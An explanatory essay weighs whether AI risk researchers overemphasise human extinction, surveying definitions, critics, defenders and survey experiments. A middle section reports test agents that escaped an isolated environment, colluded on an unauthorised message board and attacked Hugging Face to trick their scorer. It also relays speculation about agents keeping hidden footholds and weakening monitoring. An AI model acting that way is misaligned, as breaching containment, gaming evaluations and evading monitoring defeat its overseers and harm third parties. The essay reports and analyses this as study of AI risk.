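# Does the AI risk community focus too much on human extinction?

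## What counts as focusing on one scenario

Many people who study catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI) warn that it could kill every human. Critics say they focus on that one outcome at the expense of likelier or better-understood harms, and attribute this to bias or to the influence of a few forceful personalities. Defenders reply that the focus is justified by how bad the outcome would be and how probable they think it is.

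The argument flared up again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, blamed a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" for making matters worse. Four months earlier, however, Hutchinson (2026) had described a shift away from extinction in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* Her impression was that longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-run future matter greatly in deciding what to do now, had turned towards AI risks that would leave humans alive.

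Marcus and Hutchinson can both be right, because he was writing mostly about what people say in public and she was writing mostly about what they choose to work on.

### Outcomes and the paths to them

Extinction is an outcome that several scenarios could lead to. A misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might seize control and kill everyone. Terrorists might use AI to engineer a pandemic. States might fight a war with weapons that AI helped them design. Any of these could also happen without causing extinction.

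*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) splits each risk into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its model of a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI (one that far outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks), the event is that the AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and the consequence is human extinction. The same hazard and event could have a different consequence if some people survived the weapons.

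Critics who call the AI risk community narrow usually have in mind one path, takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, and one outcome, the death of everyone. According to AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, a catalogue last revised in 2024, control of the future by malign AI agents appears to be the most discussed extinction scenario. The catalogue also covers AI that empowers people with bad aims, destructive accidents, and competition that AI makes more ruinous. Someone could worry instead about an AI-designed plague that kills everyone, which changes only the path, or about a takeover with survivors, which changes only the outcome. Paths also differ in speed. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks, which strike abruptly, from accumulative ones, which build up through smaller disruptions.

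The claim that AI could cause extinction also needs its own argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists the steps in one path from disaster to extinction: something hazardous happens, it has real effects, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and then survival or recovery fails. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. An AI that could wreck the world economy would still need another way to kill people in remote places who depend little on it.

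They put the same point in terms of probability. Let C be a specified catastrophe on the scale of civilisation that AI brings about. Let E be any of three permanent endings: extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent loss of human influence. Let Q be the chance of escaping all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers endings that happen without such a catastrophe first, for example a slow transfer of authority that people can never undo. Considering only disasters in effect sets that term to zero. Sienicki and Sienicki give no numbers, and the formula only separates the cases, but it shows what a narrow view of AI risk could leave out.

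### What the outcomes are

Human extinction means that no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, a definition Sienicki and Sienicki apply strictly. A disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction while anyone was still alive, even if the few survivors could not have children.

Philosophers also use a wider term, existential catastrophe. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Toby Ord's shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

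Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes. The first is extinction. The second is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest possible productivity and control over nature). In the third, flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity but in a dismal form that cannot be remedied. In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but then permanently loses them. Bostrom complained that most discussion of existential risk had dealt only with extinction, although he considered the other classes comparably serious. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the possibilities by what gets locked in, meaning what persists for an extremely long time: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but terrible.

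The wider term, "existential risk", causes confusion outside philosophy. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, a hostile essay from 2023, points out that most people probably take it to mean human extinction, while the people who coined it meant the loss of a grand long-run future that many people don't want. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, finds something "grimly funny" in the phrase in his title and asks what could be similarly bad.

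In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) rejects extinction as the definition of existential catastrophe because of cases in which humans survive. In one, the survivors of a nuclear war or pandemic live at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, a totalitarian regime uses technology to control the whole world permanently, and most future people live badly. She also notes that some ethical theories do not treat early extinction as enormously bad, and that people who hold them may still count permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe. From an impartial standpoint, she adds, human extinction need not be a catastrophe if another kind of being replaces us, provided the successors are intelligent and sentient. Most writers on AI risk set that possibility aside and count human extinction as existential, as the table below does.

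The remaining terms are specific to AI. In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. In permanent disempowerment, humans survive but lose control over their future for good. Sienicki and Sienicki count people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and every realistic means of regaining it, so automation alone is not enough. They allow that disempowered people might be healthy and prosperous.

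Gradual disempowerment is a process that could end in extinction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well in part because they need people's work. If AI does the work more cheaply, that dependence weakens. For example, a state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. This could happen without anyone plotting it or any AI system making a sudden bid for power. The paper allows that extinction could follow, since humans need substantial resources to live and might no longer be able to obtain them.

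In power concentration, humans stay in charge, but a person or small group uses AI to gain extreme and lasting control over everyone else. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk from AI, alongside permanent disempowerment and direct extinction.

| Term | Do humans survive? | Is it reversible? | Who ends up in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
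| Extinction | No | No | AI systems after a takeover; possibly nobody after a pandemic or war |
| Existential catastrophe | In some forms | No, by definition | Depends on the form |
| AI takeover | Perhaps | Not settled by the definition; probably very hard | Misaligned AI systems |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes | No, by definition | AI systems, or institutions that humans can no longer steer |
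| Gradual disempowerment | At first; perhaps not at the end | Early on, yes; later perhaps not | Many AI systems and the institutions that run on them |
| Power concentration | Yes, at least those in control | Hard to reverse; existential if permanent | A person or small group |

The rows overlap, since an AI takeover might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Bostrom's distinction in the 2002 paper *Existential Risks* is still useful for judging reversibility. People can recover from an "endurable" harm or find ways to cope with it, while a "terminal" harm annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly.

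### Who the AI risk community is

The AI risk community has no membership list, and the people critics have in mind work in quite different places. Some are safety researchers at universities and non-profit institutes, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend and how society changes as those systems spread. *Gradual Disempowerment*, for example, has authors at Charles University in Prague, the University of Toronto and Mila in Montreal, among other places.

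Others come to the subject through longtermism or effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people's money and careers can do the most good. Kasirzadeh notes that prominent voices on superintelligence, including Bostrom, Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, often subscribe to one of these outlooks or to rationalism, a movement Yudkowsky founded to promote clearer thinking and correct bias. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes the rationalist movement as distinct from the "doomer" camp but overlapping with it.

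Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and its president, Nate Soares, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is the extinction view in its starkest form. The community also includes campaigners. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Two months later the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement saying that the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lajoie and Sridhar quote this statement in their critique of the extinction debate.

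Safety staff at the companies that build AI systems disagree with outsiders and with each other. Coxon left Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger endorsed his warning but stayed, and wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

Marcus groups Coxon's posts, the pause letter and the books by Bostrom and by Yudkowsky and Soares together as "Doomers". The label suits a camp that promotes one message but describes the wider community poorly. A finding about MIRI's public message does not carry over to the researchers who wrote about gradual disempowerment, or to the longtermists Hutchinson describes, who have shifted their focus towards power concentration.

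### Four senses of "focus"

A claim that these people focus on extinction could mean any of the following:

- Extinction takes up a large share of public talk about AI risk, in the press and on social media as well as in the community's own writing.
- People in the community have a high credence in it. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim.
- Most of the community's money and labour goes to preventing it.
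- When members of the community address the public, they choose extinction as the message.

Someone can warn about extinction without thinking it the most likely outcome or working mainly to prevent it. In a post of 9 September, Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. The post also contributed to public discussion of extinction, with 37.2 million views by the time Marcus reproduced it. But Hubinger gave only a lower bound, and if his actual estimate is a little above 10 per cent, he thinks it far more likely than not that humans will still be here in ten years. The post also doesn't show that his work is mainly about extinction. He pointed to the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, and such a plan would reduce the chance of an AI takeover whether or not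 the takeover killed anyone.

The Center for AI Safety's statement is similarly ambiguous. A person could sign it whether they think the chance of extinction from AI is 2 per cent or 80 per cent, and could be working on something else.

### When focus becomes fixation

Attention to extinction counts as fixation only if it exceeds what the likelihood of extinction, its severity and people's ability to reduce the risk would justify, or if it does not change in response to evidence.

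Two parts of the first condition, probability and how bad the outcome would be, come from Bostrom. He judges the seriousness of a risk by its probability, its scope (how many people it affects, including future generations) and its severity (how badly it affects them). The second part combines scope and severity. The condition also includes how much people can influence the outcome, because money and working hours are limited and are wasted on a risk they can't change.

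Two people can agree on how likely each AI outcome is and still have opposite priorities, because they disagree about how much work would reduce each risk. Neither need be fixated on one scenario. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person puts extinction at 4 per cent and permanent disempowerment with survivors at 12 per cent, and thinks disempowerment half as bad. Suppose also that a year's work would remove one hundredth of the extinction risk but only one two-hundredth of the disempowerment risk. Work on extinction then scores 0.0004 (0.04 × 1 × 0.01) and work on disempowerment scores 0.0003 (0.12 × 0.5 × 0.005), so extinction comes first even though it is only a third as likely. If a year's work would remove one hundredth of either risk, disempowerment would score 0.0006 and come first.

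Bostrom says openly that the severity of a risk depends on a standard of evaluation, and Greaves shows how these standards diverge. If the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, early extinction is naturally an enormous loss. It is less clear what theories based on how events affect particular people imply about extinction. A critic who rejects the first kind of theory disagrees with the longtermist's ethics, but to show fixation, the critic would have to find that the longtermist gives extinction more attention than the longtermist's own values and credences justify.

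This condition could excuse anything. If an outcome is bad enough, multiplying its badness by even a minuscule probability can make it look pressing, and Truthdig objects that the same reasoning would support a warning that your next sneeze will blow up the universe. That is one reason to ask about evidence too. The probability people assign to extinction should rest on some account of how it would happen. If that account turns out to be weak, the probability should fall, and money and labour should shift accordingly.

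People who have shifted their focus away from extinction have to meet the same standard. Hutchinson attributes the shift among longtermists partly to changes in the world, since aligning AI looks more promising than it did and the state of American government is more worrying. She also suspects sociological causes, and is unsure how far to change her own mind. Longtermists meet the standard only to the extent that they shifted because of evidence rather than a mood, even if their new priorities happen to be better.

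Which considerations matter depends on what "focus" means. If it means how likely people think extinction is, only evidence about probability should count, and it is a mistake to raise the estimate because extinction would be terrible. Decisions about money and labour should weigh probability, severity and how much can be done about the risk together. When choosing a message, its effect on listeners matters as well. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* warns that talk of extinction can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can put off lawmakers who think it sounds like science fiction. The community only partly controls how much of the public discussion is about extinction, because editors and producers choose which warnings to carry.

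## The view that extinction talk crowds out better-founded concerns

Critics outside the AI risk community mostly object that the focus on extinction takes time away from harms with better evidence behind them, such as mass surveillance, biased decision-making systems and lost jobs. Critics made the best-known versions of this argument in 2023, in response to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement.

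### The argument

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded to the statement on the day it came out. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, they argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories think that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they said, they should call for eliminating those systems rather than trying to make them safe. If they instead think the danger depends on a scientific advance that nobody can yet foresee, they should put more weight on harms that people can reduce now. The paper also expected that a "rogue human" using AI could cause any given disaster well before a rogue AI could.

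The dilemma leaves out people who think the danger is some years away but that preparing for it will take as long. These people have a reason to start early even if today's systems are harmless. Lazar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they want institutions that deal with existing risks and can also handle new ones. They would still discuss extreme future risks but not let them dominate the conversation.

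Three Montreal academics and a Google vice-president set out the case at greater length in the magazine Noema. The argument of Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction at the hands of a rogue superintelligence is speculative and extremely unlikely.
2. Other harms from AI are happening already, and researchers have documented them and proposed remedies.
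3. Attention, money and legislative time are limited, so making extinction a global priority takes them away from other harms.
4. Work on present harms does not get in the way of preventing extinction, and may help to prevent it.
5. Therefore making extinction a global priority costs more than it gains.

They support the claim about scarcity by pointing out that governments pass only so many laws a year and that people take cues from each other about what to worry about. Some rules meant to prevent extinction might also work against other goals. For example, restricting the open release of AI models could help prevent a rogue AI from emerging, but it could also make the industry less transparent and protect monopolies. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which is a known threat to the species but receives relatively little government spending because it is so improbable.

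Richards and colleagues don't want research on existential risk to stop, and they concede that talk of rogue superintelligence draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. They object only to ranking rogue superintelligence alongside pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

Their claim that present harms and extinction are asymmetric needs more support than they give it. If attention is limited, a regulator who spends a year on biased hiring software has a year less for everything else, including rogue AI. The asymmetry holds only if work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction, and some of it probably doesn't. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of removing bias and toxicity from training data, which might be a priority for someone worried about current systems but useless against an existential threat.

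Kasirzadeh made a more moderate case in Tech Policy Press in 2025. She regards existential risk as a legitimate research topic but wants governments to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, like the safety of aircraft, medicines or nuclear plants. Laws would target observable failures, companies would report near misses to a shared database, and auditors would check systems against measurable standards. She points out that people can agree that self-driving cars should obey the speed limit, even though they may never agree on the probability of extinction.

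Kasirzadeh's proposal does not depend on extinction being wildly improbable, which makes it easier to defend. Its weak point is the comparison with aviation. Aircraft became safe over decades partly because investigators learned from crashes, and nobody could learn from an extinction. She replies that the same gradual process could produce standards for more capable systems as they arrive. That might work if dangerous systems give some warning first.

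### How speculative is a rogue AI?

Richards and colleagues think there would be plenty of warning before AI could drive humans extinct. They say one species has driven another extinct in three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment. They think none of these applies to AI at present. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if mining, shipping, power generation and chip manufacture were all automated. That would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

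Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, accept that choices made before a superintelligence exists could prevent disaster. They are much less confident in the later checkpoints. A superintelligence would by definition be far better than humans at planning and persuasion, so it might get people to give it the resources or access it lacked. Richards and colleagues foresaw this objection and recommended training people and building software to resist manipulation, as companies already do against phishing, but these defences seem weak against something much cleverer than a scammer.

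An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence on both sides. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in an environment it meant to keep isolated. The models reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described them as going to extreme lengths "to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", which was to find the test's solutions.

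Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated the behaviour of the agents, which were copies of a model that each carried out a task alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately shared an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Under their agreement with OpenAI, the investigators did not assess how well its safeguards had performed, and nearly all their data came from a single week.

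Nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. In 2023 the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in the online magazine Undark that he saw no obvious path from current models to an AI that could form a hostile intent or "circumvent our every effort to contain it". The agents did circumvent one effort to contain them, so it is hard to call AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in the real world a purely hypothetical risk.

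But the incident is very weak evidence about extinction risk. OpenAI had given the models a hacking task, and they were trying to get a passing score. They showed no sign of aiming to harm people or of being able to kill them on a large scale, and they still ran on computers that humans owned and powered. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems, roughly as Richards and colleagues would have predicted.

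Cotra, one of the investigators, was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compares the attack with the cheating on tests that researchers had documented six months earlier, and says it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that after one more jump of this size, agents could be motivated to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company. They might then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of AI development. She thinks that within six months the most advanced agents will probably be capable of keeping such a foothold.

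The later steps are conjecture, and a takeover need not kill anyone. Cotra's observation that these agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, though they easily could have, is more telling. A checkpoint works only if people can see that they have reached it. The incident therefore weakens the critics' case for relying on checkpoints, though it is little reason to expect worse consequences from a takeover.

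Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?*, a summary of a discussion in MIT Technology Review, includes one contributor's view that there is no realistic pathway from present capabilities to AI killing everyone. This view does not rule out that future capabilities might provide one.

The philosopher Huw Price replied to a dismissive editorial in the journal Nature that even if extinction is unlikely, critics have to say how unlikely. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very rough upper limit on acceptable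 risk of about 1 in 10 million, based on the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight.

Richards and colleagues share the worry, raised in Truthdig, that such reasoning can make any terrible outcome look pressing. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because damnation would be infinitely bad. Price answers that this is a problem for tiny probabilities, and that the probabilities AI experts give are far from tiny.

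Those figures may not be reliable. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* objects that AI developers put numbers on things they have no framework for estimating. If that is right, it also counts against critics who confidently say extinction is extremely unlikely. Price's rule covers when to take a risk seriously but not how much to spend on it, and Richards and colleagues already accept some research, so they and Price disagree less than their language suggests.

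### Does extinction talk displace other concerns?

Even if attention is limited, warnings about extinction might draw it from topics unrelated to AI rather than from other AI harms, or might make people worry more about AI in general. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran experiments to find out how such warnings affect public opinion.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT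 to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table gives the average effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons, and the table uses the adjusted results.

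| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significance | +0.11, not significant |

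The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing existential harm, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. Participants rated immediate harm as more likely than existential harm whichever headlines they had read. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the third. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the third experiment, calculated from the published figures, is very roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

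These are good experiments on a narrow question. Participants read a handful of headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. The ratings also don't test trade-offs like a minister's choice of which bill to introduce, because a person can give every harm a ten.

Some defenders of existential risk research have read too much into the result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites it as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes herself said only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. A recent review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), rightly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

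Evidence about institutions is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement. So politicians had not abandoned present harms, but they might have done more about them without the talk of extinction.

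Swoboda and colleagues also rely on a 2023 review, by someone who works in AI governance, of policy, Google searches, social media followings and grants. After the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023, people searched for most of the researchers and organisations known for work on present harms about as often as before, or more often. The reviewer also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics, and most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. Interest in copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk, while interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by the same amount.

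The Ford Foundation's support for the League also grew, from $0.57 million over five years in 2021 to $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. The clearest sign of displacement was at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

The author admits that each of these strands is weak. The statistical estimates are valid only if nothing unmeasured drives interest in both kinds of risk, which is doubtful for a year in which AI was constantly in the news. A few months is also too short for foundations to change their priorities. The review makes it implausible that support for work on present harms suddenly collapsed, but it could have missed a slow drift of money or talent.

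Kasirzadeh and a collaborator reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023 and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction. If they are right, extinction had not crowded much else out of that literature, and the complaint applies better to hearings and newspapers than to research.

The focus on extinction also appears to do little good in public campaigns. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that communication centred on existential risk has failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths and can't relate extinction to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Even campaigners who care only about preventing extinction might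 therefore do better to talk about these topics.

### Whether AI companies benefit

Many critics add that extinction talk suits the companies that build AI. Calo thinks most of the signatories are sincere, but he sees two ways the talk could benefit companies. First, reducing bias or job losses costs a company money, whereas he expects action against extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories. Second, people who believe AI could end the world will also believe it is powerful, so businesses and governments will be afraid of falling behind. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editorial to which Price was replying, says that this fear encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation and lets executives dominate the debate. Lazar and colleagues suspected that the rules industry leaders were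 proposing would entrench those leaders' power. In 2026 Prospect still presented the extinction story as one the industry had imposed.

The charge that extinction talk helps AI companies attract investment is plausible but hard to prove. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk was responsible. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the alarm. Swoboda and colleagues also note that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played down the dangers of their products. Business Today calls public warnings about a company's own products an unlikely marketing strategy.

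Corporate interests also don't all favor warnings about extinction. Nick Clegg called for attention to current problems over speculative ones while he was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI models. Agüera y Arcas helped write the Noema essay while working at Google. If working for an AI company discredits someone's warning about extinction, it should also discredit these arguments against the warning.

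Self-interest is a reason to give less weight to an executive's testimony, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real. It also doesn't explain well why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Talking Points Memo doubted the probabilities, but it cautioned in September 2026 that AI's critics too easily dismiss each new warning as industry scare talk.

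The rules that companies will accept are better evidence than guesses about their motives. Calo notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the statement on extinction but also warned that the company would leave Europe if regulation became too burdensome. That fits the suspicion that companies would rather issue warnings than accept obligations. But Newsom vetoed the California bill on catastrophic risk partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, so rules aimed at catastrophe can also threaten the industry.

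## The view that extinction deserves the most attention

People who put extinction first argue that it would destroy more than any other disaster, that its effects would be permanent, that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably cause it by one route or another, and that it is a clear danger to warn people about. They can still think that surveillance and job losses matter. Someone can accept some of these four reasons and reject the rest. Even together, the reasons don't settle how much of a community's effort should go to preventing extinction, because that also depends on how much good additional work would do.

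### The size of the loss

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the classic argument in 1984, in a passage that the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* quotes. Parfit compares peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everybody. He says most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. He thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

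If only people alive today count, the popular ranking is correct. In a world of 8 billion, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion, and killing the rest adds only 80 million deaths. Parfit's ranking depends on the people who would have come later, none of whom will exist if nobody survives. Eighty million survivors could eventually rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for hundreds of millions of years.

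In his 2013 paper, Bostrom roughly estimated the loss in human lives. If Earth remains habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at any time, about 10¹⁶ people (ten million billion) could live normal lifespans on it. That is more than a million times the number who die in Parfit's war with survivors. On this estimate, lowering the risk of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. The estimate is much larger if people settle space or if minds can run on computers.

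The argument also affects which dangers get priority. Hutchinson thinks humanity is fairly resilient, even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, so a natural disaster is unlikely to kill everyone. But a misaligned AI might try to kill everyone if humans were in its way. She says many longtermists therefore see misaligned AI as by far the most likely cause of extinction.

The main objection comes from population ethics. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. The post *Arguments for Why Preventing Human Extinction is Wrong* mentions this view as a reason to doubt that effective altruists should spend so much on preventing extinction. It then turns to a more radical worry, that humanity ought to go extinct.

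Someone with a person-affecting view would still regard the deaths of 8 billion people as a terrible loss. At a probability of 10 per cent, about Hubinger's lower bound, the expected toll is 800 million lives, which is reason enough to act without considering the far future. But on this view, a disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would be nearly as bad as extinction. The argument therefore supports working on AI catastrophes in general, with little extra weight on those that leave no survivors.

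Bostrom's calculation also assumes that the future would be good. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) from an online debate among effective altruists, one contributor judged the value of a surviving civilisation to be positive, "but not robustly so". The contributor was optimistic mainly on theoretical grounds, arguing that a civilisation that can spread through space should find it only a little harder to spread happiness too. The contributor found the historical evidence ambiguous. A reply to another post, *Why say ‘longtermism’ and not just ‘extinction risk’?*, warns that futures full of suffering could be far worse than extinction.

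If such futures are likely enough, the enormous number of lives they would contain counts against survival. Defenders can answer that survivors could still improve a bad future, while extinction would leave nobody to improve anything. This answer works only if the survivors keep enough power to change course, so the stakes argument depends on which outcomes besides extinction could be permanent.

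### Permanence

Hutchinson's own case for focusing on extinction depends more on whether anyone can predictably influence the distant future than on the number of future lives. She thinks the effects of our actions tend to fade, often within years and especially over centuries or millennia. A reformer may improve a country's laws, but wars, inventions and later governments will probably undo the work or make it irrelevant. Extinction looks like a clear exception, because preventing it in the next decade would make a difference indefinitely and nobody could correct a failure to prevent it.

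A permanent dictatorship might be another exception. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and Hutchinson notes that advanced AI might let rulers live forever, perhaps by copying their minds onto computers. But new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI would bring a lot of it very quickly. She also distrusts her intuition about how hard it is to make lasting changes, because it comes from a world very unlike the one superintelligence would create.

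Preventing extinction now may also only postpone it. Hutchinson concedes that if humans died out a few decades later, the benefit of saving them this decade would not last either. In a comment on her post, Ben Millwood says her argument requires the risk of extinction to be high now and then fall permanently to a very low level.

The gain from removing this century's extinction risk depends on the risk in later centuries, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent in every century. Humanity would then survive nine more full centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk would raise the average to ten, a gain of one century. Now suppose the risk is 10 per cent this century and one in 100,000 in each later century. The average is then 90,000 centuries, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 100,000, a gain 10,000 times as large as in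 the first case. In general, the gain is r ÷ q centuries, where r is this century's risk and q is the risk in every later century.

Millwood says that most people who expect the risk to fall appeal to something like space colonisation, since a single disaster could not easily reach people spread across many distant worlds. He points out that the same distance might also preserve the settlers' ideas and social structures. If so, the distance that makes preventing extinction permanently valuable would also make other outcomes permanent. Another commenter suggests that the values of the first missions to other galaxies could last for this reason. Hutchinson doubts this because later, faster probes might overtake the early ones.

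Vasco Grilo, also commenting on the post, questions how much difference any one effort makes. He guesses that campaigning for the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens speeds up the change by only 3 to 10 years, so the campaign's benefits would be temporary even if the ban were permanent. He asks why work on extinction should be any different.

Grilo's question has a fairly good answer. Extinction is permanent, while campaigners who fail to ban cages this year can try again. His question is a stronger challenge to the work of a particular researcher, since somebody else might have prevented the same disaster. Millwood's objection is harder to answer. He accepts that extinction could still be special, but anyone who holds that view needs a reason to think that the future will be very safe and that little else about it will be fixed.

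### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity will go extinct if anyone builds a superintelligence, so their argument doesn't rely on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes. When asked exactly how extinction would happen, they reply that the result is easier to predict than the steps.

Their usual example is Stockfish, the top chess program. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they could easily predict that Stockfish would beat them, but couldn't predict its moves unless they were at least as good at chess. They claim the same about AI that acts in the real world. The smarter it is, the harder its actions are to predict, but the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal.

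MIRI's *The Problem*, a summary of the institute's position, explains why the goal would probably be fatal to humans. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will pass the human level and keep improving. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because long and complicated tasks require both the skill to get round obstacles and a disposition to keep trying.
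3. Its goals will probably differ from the ones its developers wanted. Training shapes a system's behaviour, and developers have no reliable way to put a particular goal inside it or to check that the goal is there.
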